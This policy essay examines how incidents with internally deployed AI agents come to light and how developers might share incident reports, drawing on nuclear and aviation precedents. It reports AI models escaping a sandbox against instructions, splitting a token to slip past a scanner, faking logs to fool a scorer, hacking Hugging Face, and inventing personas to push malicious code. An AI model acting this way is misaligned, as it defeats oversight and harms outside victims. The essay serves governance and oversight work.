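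The most useful recommendation is that a developer should begin or resume a test only when its leaders are satisfied with the risk. After an incident, it should check that its improved controls would have caught the agents, for example by replaying their actions. It should also record its decision to restart and the risk it is accepting.

If OpenAI had followed these steps in early July, someone would have had to sign a document before the tests resumed on July 7. Replaying the agents' actions might also have shown leaders the message board. But the signature alone would have changed little, because a leader who didn't know about the message board could have sincerely accepted the risk. A developer under deadline pressure could also reuse an old assessment, since one assessment can cover several runs.

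The practices aren't binding and the agencies can't enforce them, although courts may come to use them as a measure of reasonable care. They also don't address attorney-client privilege. The law firm that summarized them for the National Law Review suggests having lawyers direct investigations, where appropriate, to preserve it. A developer that takes this advice will send its frankest account of an incident through its legal department, which may not pass it up to leaders. GM's lawyers handled crash cases for years without alerting the company's general counsel.

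## How incidents with internally deployed models could become known

Even if a warning never reaches a company's leaders, the failure can still become known if someone else notices it. This is least likely when a model runs only inside the company that built it, because nearly everyone who could notice works there.

### Why internal use is hard to see

When a model is on sale, users post its mistakes online, complain or switch to a competitor, and researchers can test it themselves. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that internal deployment produces no such signals, and that most legal duties begin only when a company releases a model. Companies also publish system cards when they release models, so a research model that a company never sells may never get one. In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), Apollo Research wrote that AI researchers know least about internally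 deployed systems. Apollo acknowledged that it also had little information about how companies use them.

Internal models may also be more dangerous than public ones. A company can run a model without its usual safeguards, give it access to private code and computers, and use it for high-stakes work such as developing the next model. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August 2026, concedes that the risks of internal development and testing grow as models improve.

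Nobody outside the companies has measured how far internal models are ahead of public ones. Arnold and Llerena expect the gap to widen as developers use AI to speed up their own research and hold back models with dangerous abilities. The main model in the Hugging Face attack was unreleased, which shows that a gap exists but not how large it is.

### The model OpenAI paused

One internal model is unusually well documented because OpenAI chose to write about it in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). The model was designed to work alone for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. During limited internal use, it misbehaved in ways that OpenAI's earlier tests had not caught.

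In one case, OpenAI had the model enter a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and told it to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal messaging tool. The model instead followed the contest's instructions, which told entrants to upload their work to GitHub, a public site for sharing code. It spent an hour finding a hole in its closed environment and then uploaded its entry.

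In another case, a scanner stopped the model from using a login token to fetch other systems' private solutions. The model split the token in two so that the scanner would not recognize it, then rejoined the halves later. It wrote, both to its user and in its private reasoning, that it was doing this to get past the scanner.

OpenAI paused internal use and built new tests from these failures. It trained the model to remember instructions during long sessions and added a monitor that reviews a whole session and can pause it. When OpenAI replayed some earlier sessions, the new safeguards caught considerably more misbehavior, though it gave no figures. It judged everything the safeguards missed to be minor, including an unsuccessful attempt to log in to other employees' computing resources for no good reason. OpenAI then restored limited access.

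OpenAI published this account on July 20, the day before it publicly admitted its role in the Hugging Face break-in. It wrote that it had seen no serious evasion of safeguards since restoring access. That may have been accurate, since the break-in resulted from hacking tests rather than ordinary internal use, but nobody outside the company could tell that day how much the statement left out.

Outsiders had seen part of the evidence. Other contestants read the model's GitHub upload before OpenAI closed it, and six later record entries cite it. One of the six came from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was testing. The upload would have looked to all of them like a good contest entry, because nothing in it showed that the model had broken out of a closed environment to submit it.

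### Victims, researchers and cloud companies

The owner of a hacked system has the strongest reason to look for the culprit. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026), which opened a lawsuit against OpenAI on November 16, the company claims it realized it had lost control of its agents only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. But a victim needs good monitoring to notice a break-in, and even Hugging Face could not tell at first whose agents were responsible.

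Independent researchers can find what agents leave on public websites, as they did with the German wiki. They can't search private servers, and they may not be able to identify the agents' developer, as Transluce found with the Canadian archive.

Cloud companies can see traffic that victims and researchers can't. The agents that attacked Hugging Face used the cloud platform Modal as a staging ground, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). A cloud company could notice strange connections or a sudden jump in computing use. But it can't see the agent's instructions, so it would struggle to tell a runaway agent from an authorized test. It also has a commercial reason not to embarrass a large customer. Google runs its own cloud, so an outside provider might not see its agents' traffic.

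### Government testers

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests models with the developers' hacking filters switched off, which is close to how developers test them internally. In July 2026 it ran a hacking challenge 122 times with agents based on seven models, and gave the agents internet access so they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs.

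Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the cases, in nine of its 43 runs. In the most serious case, it tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, and when someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. In some runs, a faulty prompt had led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable by the intended route, so the rate may not carry over to other settings.

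The behavior began on July 25, but AISI noticed it only on July 28, when an agent sent data through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The alert came from general security monitoring, because AISI was not monitoring the test directly. If the agent had used an ordinary connection, AISI might have taken longer to notice. AISI also had to tell GitHub, where most of this took place, what the agents had done.

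AISI could publish all this because the agents were running on its own machines. Its security team would not have seen the same behavior on Anthropic's computers. Government testers also depend on developers to give them models, and a developer may not think to send a research prototype that it never plans to sell.

### Staff, rivals and the company's own logs

If a failure affects nobody outside the company, staff are almost the only people who can reveal it. Journalists rarely discover such failures themselves and mostly report what employees and other insiders tell them.

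OpenAI's firing of three safety researchers may have made staff less willing to talk. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe OpenAI fired them over how they communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that someone would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. OpenAI disputes their account.

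A company can learn what to search for from a rival's disclosure, as Anthropic did from OpenAI's in July. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* says that the Hugging Face case "sparked a wave of admissions". But a rival's disclosure prompts a search only for similar failures, and the company still decides whether to publish what it finds.

A company's own logs cover far more than any outsider can see, but agents can tamper with them. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had faked some records of their own actions in roughly 7% of the transcripts they examined from the Hugging Face attack. All the faking they saw was small and experimental. The agents did this to hide cheating from an automated scorer, but the same method could mislead a company searching for break-ins.

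When a company searches its logs, it is also the only one to learn the results. OpenAI told California investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, the state alleges, but it had publicly reported only 27 such incidents, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. Not all of the 80 were successful attacks, and no court has tested the claims.

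California also accuses OpenAI of refusing to give details of the full set. OpenAI replied that it had made an "extensive and transparent effort" and that the suit singled it out for a problem every major developer had found, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The state had served a subpoena in October. A subpoena can uncover failures that no outsider has noticed, but officials usually have no reason to issue one until an incident becomes public.

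### How many cases would come out

A rough calculation shows how much the chance of an incident becoming known depends on whether it affects anyone outside the developer. Suppose a victim notices a break-in and identifies who did it one time in three. This rate is based on Anthropic's first report, in which two of the three organizations had noticed nothing, and it generously counts the third as having noticed. Suppose also that outside researchers reveal one case in ten, and that staff reveal one in ten, either directly or through journalists. These last two rates are guesses.

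If the three possible sources of disclosure act independently, the chance that none of them reveals a case is 2/3 × 9/10 × 9/10, or 54%, so about 46% of the cases with an outside victim come out. Only staff can reveal failures that involve no outside contact, and 10% of those come out.

| Assumptions | Cases with an outside victim that come out | Cases with no outside contact that come out |
|---|---|---|
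| As above | 46% | 10% |
| Half the victims who notice can't tell whose agent it was | 33% | 10% |
| Staff are frightened and reveal half as many cases | 43% | 5% |
| An outside reviewer of the company's logs also reveals half of all cases | 73% | 55% |

The 46% is probably too high, because a victim's announcement also prompts researchers to look and staff to talk, so these sources often reveal the same cases. If they always did, only a third of cases would become known. The calculation also leaves out cases that a company publishes unprompted.

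The cases that become known are also a misleading sample. Suppose a developer has 20 failures with an outside victim and 80 without. About nine of the 20 and eight of the 80 would become known, so more than half of the known cases would involve an outside victim, compared with a fifth of all cases. Lawmakers who based rules on the known cases would probably concentrate on break-ins and overlook models that mislead their own developers.

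### Reports, logs and labels

One remedy is to make companies report regularly on their internal use of AI, whether or not anything has gone wrong. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is a voluntary example that assesses companies at intervals instead of models at release. METR considered whether agents inside the participating companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. METR had to rely partly on models and information that the companies chose to share.

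Official reports can also go to the wrong agency. Arnold and Llerena note that some state laws restrict how officials may share what they learn about developers' internal use. A state agency in Illinois could therefore hold evidence of a national security risk that it couldn't easily pass on.

Better logs would help anyone who later gets access to them. The federal agencies already recommend tamper-resistant logs. In the Hugging Face investigation, the transcripts that OpenAI supplied had no times for individual actions, and the company said it lacked the time and computing power to reconstruct them. Resets of the agents' environments had erased parts of many transcripts. By July 19 the agents also had administrator access to machines holding their message board, so they may have been able to alter it. A useful rule would require developers to record the time of every action and keep a copy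 of the logs where the agents can't reach it.

Labels that identify an agent's developer would help victims most. In the table, a reliable label would raise the share of cases that become known from 33% to 46%, but it would do nothing for failures with no outside contact. The agent must also be unable to remove the label. AISI's agent used fake identities and Tor. OpenAI's long-running model found a way out that its developers hadn't known about, so a label added at the official exit would have missed it.

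### What outside investigators could see

OpenAI let two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigate the Hugging Face attack. They spent six days on its premises in July and August 2026.

| Subject | What the investigators had | What they lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Records | About 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning, and 1.2 million message-board entries | Direct access to OpenAI's systems, though they could request more data |
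| Models | Free use of GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze the records | Any way to question the unreleased model that did most of the hacking |
| Staff | Conversations with nine researchers | A mandate to judge OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its planned repairs |
| Period | June 26 to July 13, though nearly all the transcripts were from July 7 or later | The message boards that agents had used since May, and their break-in to OpenAI's own systems after July 13 |
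| Publication | The right to describe the scope and terms of their work | A free hand with everything else, because OpenAI could redact non-public information |

OpenAI said that its own researchers couldn't use the main model either, because it had locked the model away after the attack. The investigators wrote that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it.

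The investigators got better access because they complained. On their first visit they had only transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion, eventually about 285. After they described these gaps in draft reports, the company invited them back twice and gave them a much broader set. They estimate that this set covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant message-board activity. If they had published after the first two days, they would have relied almost entirely on OpenAI's selection.

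They also had far more text than three people could read, so they used AI agents for most of the analysis. They caught several of the agents' mistakes late, and some errors probably remain.

Their remit excluded important questions, including how training had produced the behavior and whether the attack was part of a wider pattern. METR wants full investigations to trace misbehavior to specific training runs and check whether the planned fixes would work. It acknowledges this could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder.

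The investigators took no payment except free computing credits, of which they used roughly $400,000 worth. They knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting anyone in next time, and they admit that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions, and there is no sign that they softened an important one. But any investigator who needs an invitation faces the same pressure, which is a good argument for GovAI's proposal that governments require independent investigations of the worst cases.

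### Embedded evaluators

Investigators like these arrive after somebody has noticed an incident, but an embedded evaluator, who works inside the company for weeks or months, could notice one first. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before its release couldn't have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development.

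Anthropic was the first to give outsiders this kind of access, agreeing by mid-October 2026 to let six METR researchers see what employees can, according to Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs welcomed this but said that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", because just reading the internal documents would take most of their time. Anthropic also named the consulting company Accenture as an embedded evaluator. It will pay Accenture for the work, and the two already run a joint business group, so Accenture has more to lose than METR from a critical report. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have such ties, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

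OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which analyzes models during training. Apollo's part is the most relevant to internal deployment, since six of its staff will spend four months studying, among other things, whether models try to undermine their developer's controls during internal use (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Transluce will spend six weeks on OpenAI's own alignment tests, and METR will examine alignment and monitoring in the company's largest reinforcement learning run.

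As of the announcement, Apollo had not said when its work would begin, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, and OpenAI's evaluators had not published any results from the program. OpenAI may withhold data from Apollo to protect security or intellectual property, or because providing it is technically infeasible, but has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it is unflattering. Apollo can publish its own conclusions and describe the limits on its access, but OpenAI can restrict the supporting evidence that Apollo publishes.

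Altman promised in September that evaluators would get "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's Slack and that only two of the four groups seem to be allowed to talk to employees (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's staff, the staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

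The rule about employees matters most for failures that outsiders cannot see. Under these terms, a researcher who noticed agents passing messages in May 2026, and whose team did not act, could not have quietly told an evaluator. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the program because nobody forced OpenAI to create it, but concludes that it doesn't meet Altman's promise.

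The limits on scope also reduce how much evaluators can reveal. In the table above, a reviewer who reveals half of all cases raises the share of purely internal failures that become known from 10% to 55%. If the agreed models and dates cover only a quarter of the company's internal activity, and the reviewer reveals half of the cases there, the share rises only to about 21%. Six people working for four months have about 500 working days, so they would have to leave most of the reading to AI even to cover that quarter.

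## Confidential incident sharing among competitors

An outside evaluator who finds a failure at one developer usually has to leave it to that developer to warn the others. If the developer warns them in confidence, it avoids most of the reaction from customers and investors that follows a public announcement. Anthropic searched its records only after OpenAI's public statement in July 2026. A private warning in late May, when one of OpenAI's teams first noticed its agents misbehaving, might have started that search almost two months earlier.

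Developers have little reason to send such warnings, because the sender bears the cost and a rival gets the benefit.

### The sharing game

Suppose two developers each have one incident to report every quarter. The sender of a report loses c, which covers staff time, the risk of a leak and whatever the rival learns about the sender's methods. The rival gains b, because it can check its own systems for the same fault. In this example, b is 5 and c is 2.

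If both developers share their incident reports, each gains 3. If only one shares, it loses 2 and the other gains 5. If both withhold, neither gains or loses anything. Each developer is therefore 2 better off withholding its report, whatever the other does.

Sharing can still last if the two expect to deal with each other for years. Suppose each keeps sharing until it notices that the other has withheld a report, and then stops for good. Let w be the weight a developer gives the next quarter compared with this one, so that at w = 0.9 a gain of 10 next quarter is worth 9 today. Sharing forever is worth (b − c) ÷ (1 − w). If withholding is always noticed, a developer that withholds gets b once and nothing afterwards. Sharing is at least as good when

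w ≥ c ÷ b

With these numbers, the developers must weight the next quarter by at least 0.4.

Rivals will often fail to notice, because a developer that sends nothing may have nothing to send. If they notice with probability q, withholding saves c now and risks losing b − c in every later quarter. Sharing then lasts only when

w ≥ c ÷ [c + q(b − c)]

If they notice one time in ten, the required weight is 2 ÷ 2.3, or about 0.87. The last column of the table converts the quarterly weight into a yearly one.

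| Chance that rivals notice a withheld report | Cost of sending a report | Weight needed on next quarter | Weight needed on next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 2 | 0.40 | 0.03 |
| 1 in 4 | 2 | 0.73 | 0.28 |
| 1 in 10 | 2 | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| 1 in 100 | 2 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| 1 in 10 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.26 |

A company that discounts future profits by 10% a year would share even if rivals noticed only one withheld report in ten, but would stop if they noticed only one in a hundred. A developer that expects the next year or two to decide who leads in AI may care much less about the reports it would receive after that, so it could stop sharing even when rivals notice enough withheld reports to keep the first company sharing.

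The table also shows that halving the cost of a report helps about as much as raising the chance of noticing from 10% to 25%.

Economists studied the same problem when the US government began encouraging companies to share information about cyberattacks. *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) found that sharing lets each firm reach a given level of security for less money, but that without an added incentive, each firm tries to use the others' information while withholding its own.

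Esther Gal-Or and Anindya Ghose were more hopeful in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (2005). In their model, firms that share more also spend more on security, and sharing is most valuable when firms sell similar products, as frontier developers do. But the model assumes that customers care how secure a company is, so it may not apply to break-ins that harm people other than the firm's customers. Both papers are theoretical, so the record of two older industries is better evidence.

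### Nuclear power: inspection by peers

On September 24, 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, letting cooling water escape. Because of a misleading gauge, the operators thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency supply. The reactor was running at only 9% of full power, and they worked out the problem in about 20 minutes. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had built the reactor, urged the company to warn its other customers, but his memo stalled internally. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, knew about the event and didn't share the lesson either.

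Eighteen months later, the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, another Babcock & Wilcox plant. Its operators made the same mistake with the reactor near full power, and about half of the core melted.

U.S. nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) describes how it works. The title refers to the utilities' belief that another serious accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them.

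INPO collects reports of unusual events from every US nuclear plant, picks out the important ones and tells the other plants what to fix. About every two years, an INPO team that includes staff borrowed from other utilities also inspects each plant for roughly two weeks and rates it from 1 (best) to 5. The public doesn't see the ratings, but the utilities' chief executives do. Rees describes annual meetings where the executives learned, in front of their peers, how their plants compared. The industry's own insurer requires its customers to belong to INPO and takes the ratings into account when it sets premiums.

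In the sharing game, inspections raise q because a utility can hardly hide a string of valve failures from engineers who are reading its maintenance records. INPO can also punish a utility without ending the exchange, which makes its threats more believable than a threat to stop sharing for good.

INPO's influence depends partly on the NRC. In 1987 the NRC shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after finding that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO had criticized the plant for years with little effect, but after the shutdown its president wrote a harsh letter to the owner's board, and the company replaced its top executives.

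Safety improved in the 1980s. By the industry's figures, a typical US reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and about one in 1990. Rees gives INPO much of the credit, but the NRC tightened its rules on training and equipment in the same years, and there was no group of plants outside INPO to compare against.

Peer inspections can also miss problems. In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse, the plant with the 1977 warning, discovered that acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel in the reactor's lid. Only a stainless steel lining about three-eighths of an inch thick still held back the pressure. INPO's visits had not caught the damage.

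### Aviation: a reporter with something to gain

In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its way into Dulles Airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood their approach clearance and descended too early. A United Airlines crew had made the same mistake about six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots but had no established way to warn TWA's.

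The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting program in 1975, but pilots hesitated to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses. In 1976 the FAA handed the work to NASA, creating the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* calls ASRS the gold standard for voluntary systems run by a body other than the regulator.

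Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send reports to NASA, whose analysts read them and may call the reporter with questions. The analysts remove names and other identifying details, return the slip that carried the reporter's name, and add the report to a database that anyone can search. If a report describes a hazard that someone can fix, they alert whoever is responsible for it.

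The FAA rewards pilots who report their own unintentional violations. If a pilot reports one to NASA within ten days, the FAA may still record it but won't fine the pilot or suspend the license. The protection doesn't cover aircraft accidents, crimes or deliberate violations, or pilots whom the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years.

The waiver can be worth more to a pilot who has strayed from an assigned altitude than the time it takes to write the report. In the sharing game, c is then negative, so the pilot does best to report whether or not anybody else does. The ASRS also has much less need to detect when someone withholds a report, because its reports come from thousands of individuals. If one pilot doesn't report a confusing runway sign, another probably will.

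The ASRS has received more than two million reports, recently about 100,000 a year, and NASA says it has never revealed a reporter's identity. It is hard to say how much safer the system has made flying. A joint industry and government team estimated that the risk of death on US commercial flights fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008, but the ASRS was already more than 20 years old by then. After the 1974 crash, the FAA also required airliners to carry alarms that warn pilots when they are too close to the ground. Since people choose whether to report, changes in the number of reports can't show whether the danger has grown or shrunk.

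Collecting incident reports doesn't ensure that anyone acts on them. In January 2025, a military helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. The helicopter route had stayed open even though helicopters and commercial planes had come close to each other there 15,214 times between October 2021 and December 2024, according to investigators who reviewed voluntary reports and FAA data after the crash.

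### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

AI's nearest equivalent to INPO is the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit that the industry supports. Its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 all of its members signed a voluntary agreement to tell each other about certain risks, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. It covers these types of information:

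- **Vulnerabilities.** These are flaws that weaken a model's safety or security, such as jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards.
- **Threats.** These are attempts by outsiders to gain access to a model or manipulate it.
- **Capabilities of concern.** These are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to build biological weapons, hacking, or acting autonomously.

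Members may use what they receive only for safety and security work. In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum reported that members had exchanged vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures (*FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*). They had also used the agreement to write guidance and build test data on questions whose answers could help either a defender or an attacker. The Forum said it planned to try sharing with developers outside its membership, starting with other frontier companies. Elon Musk's AI company is not a member.

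Some members have reportedly used the Forum to protect themselves against common competitors. A blog post, *Frontier Model Forum*, relays an April 2026 Bloomberg report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing signs that Chinese companies were copying their models by training on the models' answers. This kind of sharing is easy because the three companies have the same adversary and none has to admit a mistake.

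An incident report is more awkward to share, since it describes the sender's own failure. The agreement's categories also seem to fit attacks on models better than attacks by models. A developer could report a runaway agent under "model autonomy", but the "threats" category covers outsiders who attack the model. The Forum hasn't said how many reports members have sent or named the senders, so the public can't tell whether members have ever shared an incident like the Hugging Face attack.

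If OpenAI did privately warn other members before its public statement in July 2026, the warning didn't lead Anthropic to look any sooner.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) says that sharing quickly loses its value if companies hold back for fear of penalties, lawsuits or a competitive disadvantage. It also says that voluntary channels generally suit near misses and minor incidents better than mandatory reports do. This is a reasonable view of how to get frank accounts, but the Forum's members are among the companies that would have to file mandatory reports.

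### Sharing centers and the government's clearinghouse

Cybersecurity has a longer record of rivals sharing information. In 1998 a presidential directive encouraged each critical industry to set up an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC), and banks opened one in 1999. Members send in details of attacks, often anonymously, and the center passes them on. Color labels show how far each recipient may spread the information.

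The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an equivalent center for AI, led by the Department of Homeland Security, to share information about AI security threats among critical industries. Chris Meserole, who directs the Frontier Model Forum, which runs one of the existing channels, told a House subcommittee in June 2026 that officials should strengthen those channels before creating new ones (Meserole (2026), in *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). He also asked for clear guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export laws, and on when the public could obtain information that companies had volunteered to the government.

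The Trump administration launched a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle on July 14, 2026, as a joint project of the Treasury, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security. AI developers, banks and utilities are meant to use it to coordinate fixes for software flaws. *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026) reports that, according to an official, one aim was to stop companies from duplicating work on the same flaws. The White House declined to name the participants. A Reuters report carried by Claims Journal, *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026), adds that officials worry about criminals using AI to find weaknesses in hospitals and energy networks.

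Gold Eagle borrows some features of the ASRS. Anyone can report a flaw, anonymously if they wish, through a website Carnegie Mellon University runs, and the site later publishes the flaw and the suggested repair (Mondaq's *Gold Eagle AI-Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight*). In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026), experts said the government's promises were overblown, though the program could help organizations decide which repairs to make first.

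A clearinghouse for software flaws would have been of limited use in the Hugging Face case. OpenAI could have reported the flaw that its agents exploited, but the more important news was that hundreds of agents had worked together, and such a clearinghouse has no obvious place for that.

### The 2015 Act

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets US companies exchange "cyber threat indicators", such as the addresses and methods an attacker uses, with each other and with the government. It protects them from lawsuits over the sharing and from antitrust claims, exempts what they share from public records laws, and generally stops officials from using the information to regulate the sender's lawful activities.

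The Act is due to expire on December 11, 2026, under a law approved in September, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). The National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight*, published when Gold Eagle began, gave the earlier expiry date of September 30 and warned that the program's main protections might be temporary. Congress let the Act lapse for about six weeks during a government shutdown in autumn 2025 and has since extended it for months at a time.

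Companies planning to share for years need more certainty than that. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* that industry sees the Act as central to its common defense. In the sharing game, an expiry raises c because lawyers must then consider each exchange without the Act's legal protection.

Legal protection hasn't been enough on its own to sustain information sharing. The Department of Homeland Security runs an automated service for exchanging cyber threat indicators under the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Although the Act was in force throughout, the department's inspector general reported in 2024 that the amount shared had fallen by 93% between 2020 and 2022, partly because one large federal contributor had stopped sending data.

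It would also cover only some AI incidents. If an agent broke into a server, the developer could share the agent's methods as threat indicators, but the Act wouldn't stop the server's owner from suing over the break-in. A finding that a model hides its mistakes during training probably isn't a threat indicator.

### Antitrust doubts

Competitors who exchange information also have to worry about antitrust law, which forbids agreements to fix prices or limit output. Private plaintiffs can sue for three times their losses. In a 1969 antitrust suit, the Justice Department accused the four largest US carmakers of using a research-sharing agreement to delay installing pollution controls. The companies settled without admitting the charge.

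In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC issued a statement that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to violate antitrust law. The statement covered technical details such as attack signatures, not prices, customers or business plans. According to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, warnings about model vulnerabilities, misuse and incidents could be treated similarly, while discussing release dates or the pace of development carries more legal risk.

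An incident report can contain both safety warnings and commercially sensitive information. Suppose a developer warns competitors that its agents shared passwords on a hidden message board, and adds that it will restart training in six weeks, once it has fixed the problem. Rivals could use the restart date to estimate when to expect the developer's next model. A developer can usually leave out such details without making the warning less useful.

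Enforcers see little need for an antitrust exemption. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect the leading companies from newcomers. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust work, offered to meet any developer with a concrete concern. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the department's antitrust division, argued that the law already allows genuine safety work. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the companies' request a ruse.

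OpenAI agrees that its current safety talks with Anthropic and Google don't need an antitrust waiver, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*. That makes antitrust a weak excuse for silence about incidents. But official statements bind only the agencies that make them, and Mondaq notes that private plaintiffs might still sue.

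Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a narrow exemption, reportedly now part of the annual defense bill. It would cover sharing about cyber and biological threats, Chinese attempts to take data, and loss of control over AI systems. Including loss of control would protect reports that the 2015 Act probably doesn't cover.

The larger legal question is about agreements to slow down. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked contributors in November whether the law should specially protect rivals who coordinate the release of new capabilities. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* says that existing exemptions, such as the one for joint research, would only partly protect such agreements. A developer doesn't need to settle this question to warn a rival about a break-in, and both companies may prefer to keep the two subjects separate.

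### Do AI developers meet the same conditions?

| Condition | Nuclear power (INPO) | Aviation (ASRS) | Frontier AI, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does one company's failure hurt the others? | Yes, all of them | Partly | Partly |
| What could a rival gain from a report? | Little | Little, since names are removed | Possibly a lot |
| Would anyone notice a withheld report? | Often, through inspections | Rarely, but others may report the same hazard | Rarely |
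| Who receives the reports? | A body the industry pays for | An agency with no power over pilots | A body the industry pays for |
| Is there a reward for taking part? | Better ratings, cheaper insurance | Protection from penalties | Other members' information |
| Does the public learn of serious events another way? | Yes | Yes | Sometimes |

After Three Mile Island, a second reactor accident might have ended nuclear power in the United States, so every utility wanted the worst plant to improve. Polls suggest that the public also judges AI developers together. But after OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, competitors used the news to promote their own products, and no developer seems to expect one incident to shut down the others. A much worse incident could change their minds, as Three Mile Island changed the utilities'.

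In 1979 most US utilities had no competitors in the territories where they sold electricity, so telling another plant about a faulty valve lost them no customers. Airlines did compete, but a report about a confusing runway sign doesn't help a rival win passengers. AI developers compete directly, and explaining how training made an agent very persistent could help a rival build a more capable one. In many reports, they could avoid this risk by describing what the agent did and how they caught it, and leaving out how they trained it.

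The biggest gap in the Frontier Model Forum's incident sharing is in noticing when a member stays silent. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations sends in inspectors, but the Forum hasn't announced any power to look at a member's logs. Embedded evaluators could fill part of the gap if their contracts let them confirm to the Forum that a developer had shared its findings, without repeating the contents. The Forum's small size helps a little, since six members can question each other directly more easily than 60 could.

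NASA was a neutral recipient of pilots' incident reports because it neither regulated pilots nor worked for the airlines. INPO, the nuclear industry's own body, wasn't neutral, but its inspections and the NRC's presence made up for this. The Frontier Model Forum is funded by the AI industry and has neither inspections nor a regulator behind it. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to found a safety standards body by early 2027 without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. INPO also began as a private body, but the NRC could already shut down nuclear plants.

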